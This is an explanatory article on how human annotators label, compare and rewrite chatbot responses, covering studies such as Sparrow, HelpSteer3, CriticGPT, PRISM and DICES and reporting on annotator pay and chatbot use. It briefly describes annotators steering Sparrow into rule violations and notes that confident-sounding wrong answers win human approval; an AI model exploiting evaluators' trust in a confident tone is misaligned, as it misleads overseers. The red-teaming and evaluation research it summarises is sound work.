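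Marking errors took workers about six minutes per question, the same as comparing answers. But they had the relevant passages, so they didn't have to know the subject or look for a source. This made checking facts much easier than it usually is.

### Judging whether a response broke a rule

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow had to follow written rules, such as not making assumptions about the user that the dialogue didn't support. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) includes the instructions for a task in which annotators tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule. They chose a topic that might lead it to do so, steered an otherwise reasonable conversation toward that topic, and then reported whether Sparrow had broken the rule.

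Developers can train a model on such yes-or-no judgements to estimate how likely a response is to break each rule, and lower the reward for responses that probably break one. Unlike most rubric criteria, a rule applies to every conversation, so the model can learn it from examples on many topics.

Provoking failures is useful because a well-behaved chatbot may break a rule too rarely in ordinary conversations to supply many examples. But the share of provoked conversations that contain a violation doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter one. An annotator who has spent a whole conversation trying to trick a chatbot may also count a doubtful case as a violation.

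A response can follow every rule and still be useless, so Sparrow's annotators also chose which response they preferred. Before choosing, they answered narrower questions, such as whether a response was plausible and whether its accompanying evidence supported it. Asking these separately makes sense because a plausible claim can come with a quotation that doesn't support it.

### Rewriting the response

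For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia split the work between reviewers and editors. Reviewers wrote 2 to 10 sentences of feedback on a response, starting with how helpful it was. Three to five people reviewed each response, and the researchers kept the feedback from the three who agreed most. Editors then rewrote the responses to follow this feedback. They skipped responses that most reviewers considered perfect, which needed no changes, or useless, which needed a new answer. The published data contains feedback on about 82,000 responses and edits of about 14,000.

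The researchers used the feedback to train a model that criticises responses, and used the edits as demonstrations to train another that revises them. Each edit also provides a comparison in which the edited response beats the original. At first, the revising model returned about 30% of responses unchanged, even when the feedback named clear faults. Editors had kept most of the original wording, so the model could predict most of an edit correctly by copying the original. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on the comparisons stopped this copying.

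The method assumes that the edited version is better than the original. Early in the project, editors often ignored the feedback and made whatever changes they thought were needed. These edits shortened responses by 122 characters on average, whereas edits that followed the feedback lengthened them by 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors preferred deleting text because it is easier than writing it. The researchers had these tasks redone and used the bad edits as further examples of losing responses.

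In a small test, annotators compared the original model's responses with those from the full system, which wrote, criticised and revised several drafts. They judged the system's response better for 16 prompts, worse for 7 and about the same for 21. This is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

A response can also need rewriting when all its facts are right. In 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors on projects for Google and Meta flagged and rewrote "preachy" answers. Suppose a user asks how much alcohol is in a bottle of wine, and the chatbot gives the right figure followed by a lecture about drinking. An annotator can keep the figure and delete the lecture. Comparing the two versions then teaches a reward model mainly about the lecture, whereas two separately written answers would differ in many other ways. If the annotator also corrects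 a fact or improves the layout, the comparison no longer isolates the tone.

People can recognize when a response is lecturing without looking anything up, but they disagree about when a lecture is appropriate, as OpenAI's *CoVal* study showed. A company that pays annotators to rewrite responses has to settle this in its instructions, so the model partly learns the company's idea of what is preachy.

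### Do annotators notice what is wrong?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. For other versions, they instructed the models to use simple or complex language, or gave no special instruction.

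Crowd workers checked 1,500 responses for seven kinds of error, with instructions to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked about 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. The figures below leave out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone | Factual errors, according to workers | Factual errors, according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
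| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. They reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, which may be why they contained fewer errors.

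The method may explain some of this. The researchers had only about 60 responses of each type, and they knew what they were testing. They also seem to have taken the most common answer among several workers, as they did in an earlier experiment, so an error that only one worker noticed would usually be lost. This is a general problem with finding errors by majority vote, because one person who looked up a date may be outvoted by three who didn't.

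The workers probably didn't look up much. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. But a lack of sources can't fully explain the missed errors, because workers also missed most cases in which an assertive response misrepresented information in the prompt, even though the prompt was on their screen. They reported this in 2.6% of responses, while the researchers reported it in 19.3%.

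Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect in the earlier experiment. They sometimes showed workers a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as false and self-contradictory more often, even though changing the prompt doesn't make a response's facts less accurate. This is better evidence of a halo effect than the high correlation between correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, because the researchers changed only whether the response fitted the prompt.

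Assertive responses also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be because good answers tend to sound confident, but a developer who trains on these scores could be rewarding the tone that makes mistakes harder to see. Researchers have also found that training on human approval can raise evaluators' error rates on hard tasks.

Annotators may also notice an error and leave it, because correcting it takes work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels that a model had filled in. These annotators showed a weak tendency to report too few errors, and those who viewed AI more favourably left more mistakes uncorrected.

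### Does a model's critique help?

One response to this problem is to have another model read the text first and point out possible faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) with CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise code. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what reviewers should find.

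Other contractors then reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, yet CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. On a separate set of natural mistakes, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews also contained more trivial complaints and invented bugs, but fewer than CriticGPT's own critiques did, because contractors often deleted its comments.

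McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing critiques and gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. The comparison probably overstates how much critiques help people find problems, because the critic had already selected suspicious answers. Contractors may also have accepted some critiques that were wrong.

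More recent studies show what happens when the help is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people check sentences from Google's Gemini with help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output.

When the model's verdict was right, people who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, and overall they were no more accurate. People who saw only the model's search results and quotations were right 79% of the time when its verdict was right. When its verdict was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, about the same as the 62% for people without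 help. Quotations from a web page can be useful even when the model draws the wrong conclusion from them.

These percentages combine missed errors (accepting a false sentence) with false alarms (rejecting a true one). The benefit also didn't last. With practice, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75% to 83%. The quotations then made no significant difference on sentences the fact-checker was unsure about, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate.

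Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar problem with a wider range of questions. Participants saw the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, each with a short explanation. On the questions where the model was least confident, this raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model was right and 5.3 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The improvement therefore came mostly from participants adopting the model's correct answers, and they caught few of its mistakes.

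Showing people arguments for both sides might make them more critical. In Jain and colleagues' study, this stopped people from relying too much on a wrong verdict, but it also removed the benefit of a correct one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a better result for people judging debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Jain and colleagues let each side make its case only once, and that may not have been enough for people to see which argument was weaker.

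### Which errors need more than a careful reading?

Annotators readily catch faults they can see by reading the prompt and response once. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, chance-corrected agreement on whether a model had refused a reasonable request was 0.94. When one of two side-by-side responses had been written for a different prompt, annotators rated it lower over 97% of the time. In the experiment on tone, their estimates of how often responses went off topic were mostly close to the researchers' own.

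Some faults are visible but take time to find, because the annotator has to compare one piece of text with another. A summary may change a figure from the original article, or a long answer may repeat a point in different words. A second reader doesn't always catch these faults. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) rechecked 100 labels that described research papers and had already passed a human quality check, and found 26% of the labels wrong. The annotators had often overlooked fine details.

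Annotators need a source to catch a false date or an invented quotation. Agreement on factual errors was 0.64 in Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, well below agreement on refusals. Wu and colleagues gave annotators the relevant passages, so part of the task became comparing texts. Similarly, anyone with the shop's policy beside them could correct the refund reply in a few seconds.

Other errors take expertise to catch, even when sources are available. McAleese and colleagues found that experienced programmers sometimes missed bugs because they didn't know a particular software library. Xu and colleagues' participants, working without help, answered only 38% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Someone who can't follow the science has little to go on except how convincing an answer sounds, even though checking an answer can be easier than producing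 one. Omissions are also hard to catch because the annotator has to know what a complete answer would include. Companies therefore recruit people with relevant skills. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) reports that the training-data platform Outlier was courting journalists, who know how to check quotations but still need enough time to do it.

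## When annotators disagree, is one of them wrong?

If one annotator flags a false refund date and another accepts it, one of them has made a mistake. But suppose two annotators compare replies to a customer whose refund is late. One reply just gives the correct date, and the other gives the same date after a long apology. The annotators could choose differently for at least four reasons:

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What the developer should do |
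|---|---|---|
| A slip | One annotator misread the date | Correct the label |
| An unclear instruction | One took "more helpful" to mean more informative, the other more sympathetic | Rewrite the task and ask again |
| A difference in values or taste | One likes apologies and the other finds them tiresome | Keep both answers |
| No settled opinion | One didn't care and clicked at random | Discard that answer |

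A developer can't tell from the labels alone which of these happened, because all of them produce the same split, with one vote for each reply. Asking the annotators again helps, because someone who misread the date will usually correct the answer. Someone who understood "helpful" differently will probably repeat the answer until the developer defines the word. Someone who dislikes apologies will keep the same preference even after that, and someone with no opinion may answer differently each time.

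### How much disagreement is a matter of taste?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, where several people had judged each pair of responses. They counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were disputed. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs that Nvidia had left out of the published version because annotators disagreed so much.

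The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair. These were some of the most common:

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

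In one example, a user asked the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. One response described itself as a reliable server, while the other displayed the program's command prompt and waited for input. The user could have wanted either, so two annotators could prefer different responses without either being wrong.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences. Their evidence is suggestive, but they inferred the causes from the responses instead of asking the annotators. Two responses can differ in length, for example, while annotators disagree about them for another reason.

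### Does it matter whom the developer asks?

If people disagree because of their values, the result of an annotation project depends on who takes part. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their participants were English speakers from around the world. Before their conversations with language models, they completed a survey, described their values in their own words and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a wide spread.

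The participants then chatted with language models. They could choose any topic in some conversations, but in others they had to pick something that mattered to them or that people in their community disagreed about. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the model they had rated highest. The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that participants wouldn't anchor later scores on earlier ones.

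The models' rankings changed depending on who rated them. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that even random groups of 100 people produced quite different rankings. People in different places also asked about different topics, and the topic affected the rankings.

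In another experiment, the researchers let a sample of participants choose one model for everybody and measured how much other people liked the choice. Larger samples tended to choose better. All-male samples tended to choose models that suited other people less well. In the American data, samples of 100 white participants chose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better than those chosen by representative samples, but suited non-white participants worse. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when participants compared it with up to three others.

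The choice of annotators also matters for safety. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited people of different ages and ethnic groups and later excluded 19 for poor work. Raters answered questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" rating.

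A safety expert also labelled each conversation, and other experts checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority label in 34% of conversations. The expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in only 4%. A developer who used the crowd's label would accept about 105 conversations that the experts would reject. These experts also write the guidelines for raters and presumably know the company's rules better than the crowd does, so the disagreement doesn't show that experts and the public hold different values.

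Most annotation projects use only three to five raters for each item, so the label can depend on which raters are chosen. Suppose 40% of the public would call a conversation unsafe. A majority of five randomly chosen raters would call it unsafe about 32% of the time. With 100 raters, the majority would almost always call it safe, but the label wouldn't show that two in five people disagreed.

### Answers from people who have no opinion

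The case for keeping both answers depends on both annotators having had a preference. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change its results considerably.

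Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators do the same. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method used for InstructGPT.) They place annotators' answers on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the annotator values, to genuine preferences, which stay much the same over time and across wordings. Between these are constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. For instance, someone may find a neutral answer balanced one day and evasive the next. Separately, an answer can be a measurement artifact, such as a high score from someone who misread the scale.

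They recommend discarding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, asking better questions where people construct preferences, and fixing the task where it causes confusion. Developers should keep genuine preferences even when they conflict. To find out which kind of answer they have, developers can vary the question and see whether the answer changes:

| What the developer does | What a changed answer suggests |
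|---|---|
| Repeats the item later | No real opinion |
| Asks the same thing in different words | A preference constructed from the wording |
| Reverses the order of two responses | Carelessness or an effect of the order |
| Asks about other items that involve the same value | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

These checks won't detect a misunderstanding that an annotator applies consistently, such as always taking "helpful" to mean "informative". Interviews can reveal such misunderstandings, and so can a statistical comparison of how different groups respond to the same item.

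Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first check on PRISM. They found 683 pairs of similar prompts from the same participant, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them. Fewer than half of these 136 pairs involved the same response, so many of the differences may show only that the participant liked one response more. They therefore focused on 44 pairs with the same prompt, response and model.

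They classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant had given "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another had given scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

The researchers inferred these categories mainly from the content. They classed all 18 conflicts over greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. They also describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but some pairs may have come from the same one. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two responses at a time from the same model, and a model can easily produce the same greeting twice. Someone who saw two identical greetings might have moved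 the sliders apart because the task seemed to require a winner.

For the check on wording, the researchers used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. The researchers chose three pairs of requests they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

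One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and others might disagree. On average, participants rated the first reactor request worse than the second (about 80 versus 65). The wording may have misled them, or they may have noticed a real difference. The first request sounds more like sabotage, and the second more like a reckless attempt to produce more power.

### Does a changed answer mean there was no preference?

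A weak preference can also produce changing answers. Suppose an annotator prefers the shorter of two replies 75% of the time. If the annotator compares them twice and the choices are independent, both choices will match with probability 0.75² + 0.25², or about 63%. For someone with no preference, the probability is 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a weak preference like this is real and that developers can reasonably train on it.

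These two annotators are hard to tell apart, however. The researchers suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items for each annotator. With 20 repeats, the annotator with weak preferences would match their earlier answers about 12 or 13 times and the one with no preferences about 10 times, but chance alone often changes such totals by two or three. Twenty repeats are enough to identify someone who clicks at random when the other annotators are nearly always consistent, but not to show that a given person has no opinion on a specific question.

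*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) avoided the problem by keeping only strong preferences. The study asked ten participants to judge the same pairs of responses again three days later. Their "slightly better" choices were too inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" choices. This is sensible for a test, but a model trained only on such choices would learn nothing about weaker preferences.

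Developers can also prevent some non-attitudes by letting annotators say they have no preference. Nvidia's tie-breaking rule for HelpSteer2 instead recorded a lack of preference as a preference for the shorter response.

### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100, but their detailed results show smaller effects. They repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure matches the sum of these two percentages, but a developer who filters out inconsistent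 annotators would use only the more consistent half.

The two halves' average ratings differ by 13 points, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points. PluriHarms also contains many borderline requests, whose verdicts flip more easily than those on clear ones. To find out how many flips come from inconsistency, one would also need to count how many occur when keeping a random half of the annotators.

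The larger problem is how the researchers measured inconsistency. No PluriHarms participant rated the same request twice, so they grouped requests by theme and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if they had grouped that person's ratings at random. A low ratio counts as consistent. But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, as in this invented example:

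| Request | Annotator X | Annotator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: how do banks detect stolen cards? | 80 | 10 |
| Fraud: how can I use a stolen card without getting caught? | 80 | 90 |
| Privacy: how do schools store grades? | 60 | 10 |
| Privacy: how can I get into a pupil's private file? | 60 | 90 |

X gives every request on a theme the same rating and has a ratio of 0, which counts as perfectly consistent. Y rates harmful questions higher than harmless ones and has a ratio above 1, which counts as inconsistent. Y's average rating is also lower, at 50 compared with X's 70. PluriHarms found the same pattern, with the less consistent half of annotators rating the requests as less harmful. It interprets this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results, but the pattern could also appear if some careful people judge each request while others react to the topic. Filtering out inconsistent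 annotators would then remove the careful ones.

Age, gender, politics and other traits explained almost nothing about why some annotators were more inconsistent than others, so this filter probably wouldn't remove one demographic group more than another. It would still disproportionately remove people with permissive views.

DICES used better reasons for excluding people, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but its filter still removed 14 of the 61 men and only 5 of the 62 women. The men may have been more careless, but the remaining ratings come from a different mix of people. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to separate sincere disagreement from noise. At a minimum, a developer can check whether a filter changes the mix of annotators and their average rating.

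### One label, a spread of labels or several models?

Developers usually combine the annotators' answers into one label. This works well when there is a right answer and people tend to make different mistakes, as when five experienced readers voted on which articles a model had written. A single label is also convenient when a developer needs one policy for everyone. But when six people out of ten prefer a short reply and four prefer a long one, a majority label leaves that split out of the reward model's training data.

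With the Bradley-Terry method, training on that one label keeps widening the gap between the two rewards, because a larger gap always lowers the penalty. Training on all ten votes stops at a gap of about 0.41, which corresponds to a 60% chance of preferring the short reply.

Even then, the gap doesn't show whether everyone slightly prefers the short reply or two groups want opposite things. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 scores predicted an average gap of 1.57 points between two responses when annotators agreed and 1.22 when they disagreed. When annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34. Training on every individual score made the predictions more cautious, but they still didn't clearly separate disputed pairs from agreed ones.

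They therefore trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each response. They then measured how often the models gave a higher disagreement score to a pair that annotators disputed than to one they agreed on, which would happen half the time by guessing. The new models did this 16 percentage points more often than ordinary reward models. A developer could use these predictions to tell when a chatbot should ask what the user wants. The predictions could also improve tests that use model graders, which tend to pick a winner even when people disagree and so can penalise a chatbot for asking.

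Ghafouri and colleagues object that a method like this can count non-attitudes as diversity. If 100 people rate a greeting at random, their scores look like a deep division. Asking people to rate the same response twice can help separate the two. Suppose people's ratings of a response have a variance of 400, and the squared difference between one person's two ratings averages 200. Half of that, 100, estimates the variance due to inconsistency in each person's ratings. The other 300 reflects lasting differences between people, although some of these may be in how they use the scale or understand the question.

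A developer can also train separate models for different groups or individuals. Li and colleagues found that they could predict annotators' harm ratings better by adapting safety models to each individual than by using a consensus. Demographic groups are a much weaker guide to people's ratings. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers included combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Earlier studies of toxic language conflict on whether demographics matter, as Zhang (2025) notes in *Proposal: From One-Fit-All to Perspective Aware Modeling*. One found that demographic groups predicted annotators' labels no better than random groups, while another found a link between background and opinion.

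A model for "women over 45" would therefore be wrong about many women over 45. A model for each person avoids this, but it needs many ratings from that person and suits some questions better than others. A chatbot can give short answers to people who like them without affecting anyone else, but the person who rated the second reactor request 0 shouldn't receive instructions for carrying it out.

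## How do time limits, pay and chatbot use change the data?

Developers can learn from annotators' disagreements only if annotators give their own answers, have enough time and get the same instructions. Reporting from 2026 suggests paid annotation often doesn't meet these conditions. Most of this reporting relies on workers' testimony, which is better evidence of how they work than of how accurate their labels are.

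### From the client to the annotator

AI companies buy annotation from data firms such as Mercor, Scale AI (which runs the platform Outlier) and Surge AI (which runs DataAnnotation). Mercor hired over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a January 2026 Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint. By August 2026, Mercor was paying contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

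Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers for The Verge's *You Could Be Next*. He describes a cycle that starts when an AI company finds its model is weak at, say, chemistry. The company orders data from a data firm, which finds chemists to produce a batch. Work then stops while the AI company tests how the data affects the model. Afterwards it may order more, change its requirements or drop the project.

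Several people handle each piece of work. A contractor whom Dzieza calls Katya first worked on a project in which people wrote a prompt, an ideal response and a checklist of criteria, then sent them to reviewers. She never learned whose model she was training, because managers only mentioned "the client". Workers who learn who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

Keeping a model's purpose secret from annotators can affect their labels. An annotator could choose more easily between a friendly reply and a brief one if they knew whether the model was for a bank or a companionship app. Otherwise, annotators have to guess, and different guesses can look like different preferences.

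### Less time for each task

Nearly every worker Dzieza spoke with said that demands grew, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. One retail expert, who had to write requests that a model would fail, saw her limit for each task drop from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. Katya's third project required her to write such requests as well as rubrics, with no extra time and for $8 an hour less. Another contractor told the news site Bianet that a client had cut the time for each task and that she earned nothing for tasks that ran over.

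Not paying annotators for extra time discourages them from checking facts. Suppose an annotator earns $5 for judging a response within 10 minutes, which is $30 an hour. If looking up a date takes another six minutes, the rate falls below $19 an hour. The annotator therefore earns less per hour on the responses that need the most care. An annotator who skips the check can still mark the date as correct, and the label won't show that nobody looked it up.

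It is less clear how much accuracy suffers in practice, because none of these workers' accounts compares labels from before and after a cut in time, and people who talk to reporters about bad conditions may not be typical. The Wall Street Journal also interviewed an automotive journalist who finds the work challenging and says it has improved his writing.

Earlier experiments give only indirect evidence about time limits. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers probably worked quickly, and they missed most factual errors in assertive text, but they also missed errors that took no research to find. In *JudgmentBench*, the faster half of the attorneys' tasks gave about as good a ranking as the slower half. However, a lawyer may finish quickly because the answer is obvious rather than because the paid time has run out. A direct test would give randomly chosen groups the same responses but different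 time limits and count the errors each group missed.

Pay can also change who does the work. In November 2025, Business Insider reported that Mercor had ended a project for Meta in which contractors did tasks such as ranking model outputs. Two people offered places on its replacement said the work looked similar. According to Dzieza, the hourly rate fell from $21 to $16. Some annotators will refuse such an offer, so the labels may change even if the task and instructions don't. This case doesn't show whether the cheaper labels are worse, and neither does Ito and Kashima's experiment, because they changed the task along with the pay.

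The complaints extend beyond Mercor. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time and invasive screen monitoring. Surge AI faces claims of wage theft. Both cases concern the treatment of workers and give no evidence of how accurate the data was.

### Instructions that change

The contractor who spoke to Bianet also said that the rubrics changed constantly and that team leads rarely answered questions about them. Ruth Fowler, a screenwriter who wrote about her annotation work in *I Work in Hollywood*, went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. In an extract published by Longreads, she reports that Mercor replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

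New instructions may well be better than the old ones, for example by defining a word that annotators had understood in different ways. But combining labels from before and after the change causes problems. Suppose annotators make 1,000 comparisons between a long, friendly reply and a short, plain one. The instructions favour friendliness for the first 600 comparisons and brevity for the other 400. If annotators always follow the instructions, the long reply wins 60% of the combined comparisons.

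A reward model trained on all 1,000 comparisons would favour the long reply just as strongly as if six in ten people preferred it. But in this example, annotators with the same instructions always agreed.

A developer can avoid this by recording which version of the instructions applied to each label. The developer can also estimate how much the change matters by having the same annotators judge some early items again under the new version, then allowing for answers that would have changed even under the old one.

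Contractors see only their own part of a project, so their accounts can't show how often mixed instructions reach a finished dataset. But Nvidia's *HelpSteer3* shows that its editors' early and late work differed measurably before Nvidia had the early edits redone.

### Chatbot answers in human data

When the retail expert's time limit got shorter, she switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her request harder for a model. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the request sounded AI-generated and, if it did, to make it sound more human. A Mercor spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI.

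Researchers have measured chatbot use among crowd workers, though mostly for writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on older human summaries and on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts, then applied it to the workers' 46 new summaries. It labelled 15 (33%) as machine-written under a strict threshold and 21 (46%) under a looser one. With so few summaries, the true share could have been from about a fifth to three-fifths. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human, which gives some support to its results.

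In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with 168 workers on another site, Prolific, and again estimated that about a third had used a language model. They then tested ways to prevent this with 720 workers. The estimate was 28% when they did nothing, and 16% when they asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image that workers couldn't copy. There was other strong evidence that 31 workers had used a model, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 of them admitted it.

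Workers earned roughly $15 an hour in the first study and £9 to £10 in the second. Pay at that level didn't prevent chatbot use, but neither study varied the pay to test whether higher pay would have reduced it.

These 2023 figures are for summarising, which chatbots do easily, and don't measure how many people ask a chatbot which of two replies is better. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used language models for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers reported seeing machine-written ones. Six of those 44 had kept them in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

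How much chatbot use harms the data depends on the task. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled as machine-written kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than the human ones (40% compared with 31%), but they were much more similar to one another. A developer who wants demonstrations of good summaries might not mind. But a developer who pays for preference labels wants the annotator's own opinion, and a label produced by a chatbot doesn't record it.

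Copied labels can also make the data look more reliable than it is. Suppose honest annotators agree with each other, and with a certain chatbot, on 65% of comparisons. If a third of the annotators copy that chatbot, about one in nine pairs of annotators will always agree because both are copying, and overall agreement will rise to about 69%.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, on both easier and harder tasks. Crowd workers agreed with the coders less often, so a crowd worker who secretly switched to a chatbot could look like a better annotator. The tasks came from published research and had written coding rules, so the result may not apply to questions of taste.

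### What quality controls catch

Dzieza reports that data firms strictly forbid annotators to use AI and say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and prevent cheating. According to Bianet, Mercor says it accepts only 1% to 2% of applicants. Its spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that many of its experts feel responsible for making the models' results accurate and thoughtful. Another spokesperson told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job from project-based work. None of these statements includes an error rate, so outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

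| Control | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Applicants take an interview or a quiz before they start | Carelessness once the paid work begins |
| Known answers | The firm hides items it has already answered among the ordinary ones | Mistakes on items that are harder or have no right answer |
| Second review | Another person checks the work | Mistakes that both people make |
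| Activity tracking | Software records working time and computer use | A chatbot on a phone |

Mercor's applicants start with a video interview conducted by an AI, and a small percentage have to share their screens. Passing shows that someone can do the work, but they may work differently when tasks are scarce and time is limited. A quiz also requires questions with correct answers, as when Chen and colleagues tested support agents on a shop's guidelines.

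Hidden items with known answers check annotators throughout a project, but a few of them can't measure accuracy precisely. If a firm hides ten and requires eight correct answers, an annotator who is right 90% of the time will pass about 93% of the time, and one who is right only 70% of the time will still pass 38% of the time. More items would separate the two better, but they wouldn't reliably expose a chatbot user. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that machine-written answers can pass standard quality checks. Hidden items also don't suit matters of taste, such as whether a reply apologises too much, because these have no known answer. A firm that treats the majority's choice as correct will remove people with unusual tastes along with careless ones.

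A second reviewer can catch mistakes, but a reviewer with the same time limit as the annotator has the same reason not to look up a date. Review improves annotators' later work only if they hear about their mistakes. Dzieza reports that workers on Surge AI's platform can lose access to all tasks without being told why, so they and their colleagues learn nothing from it.

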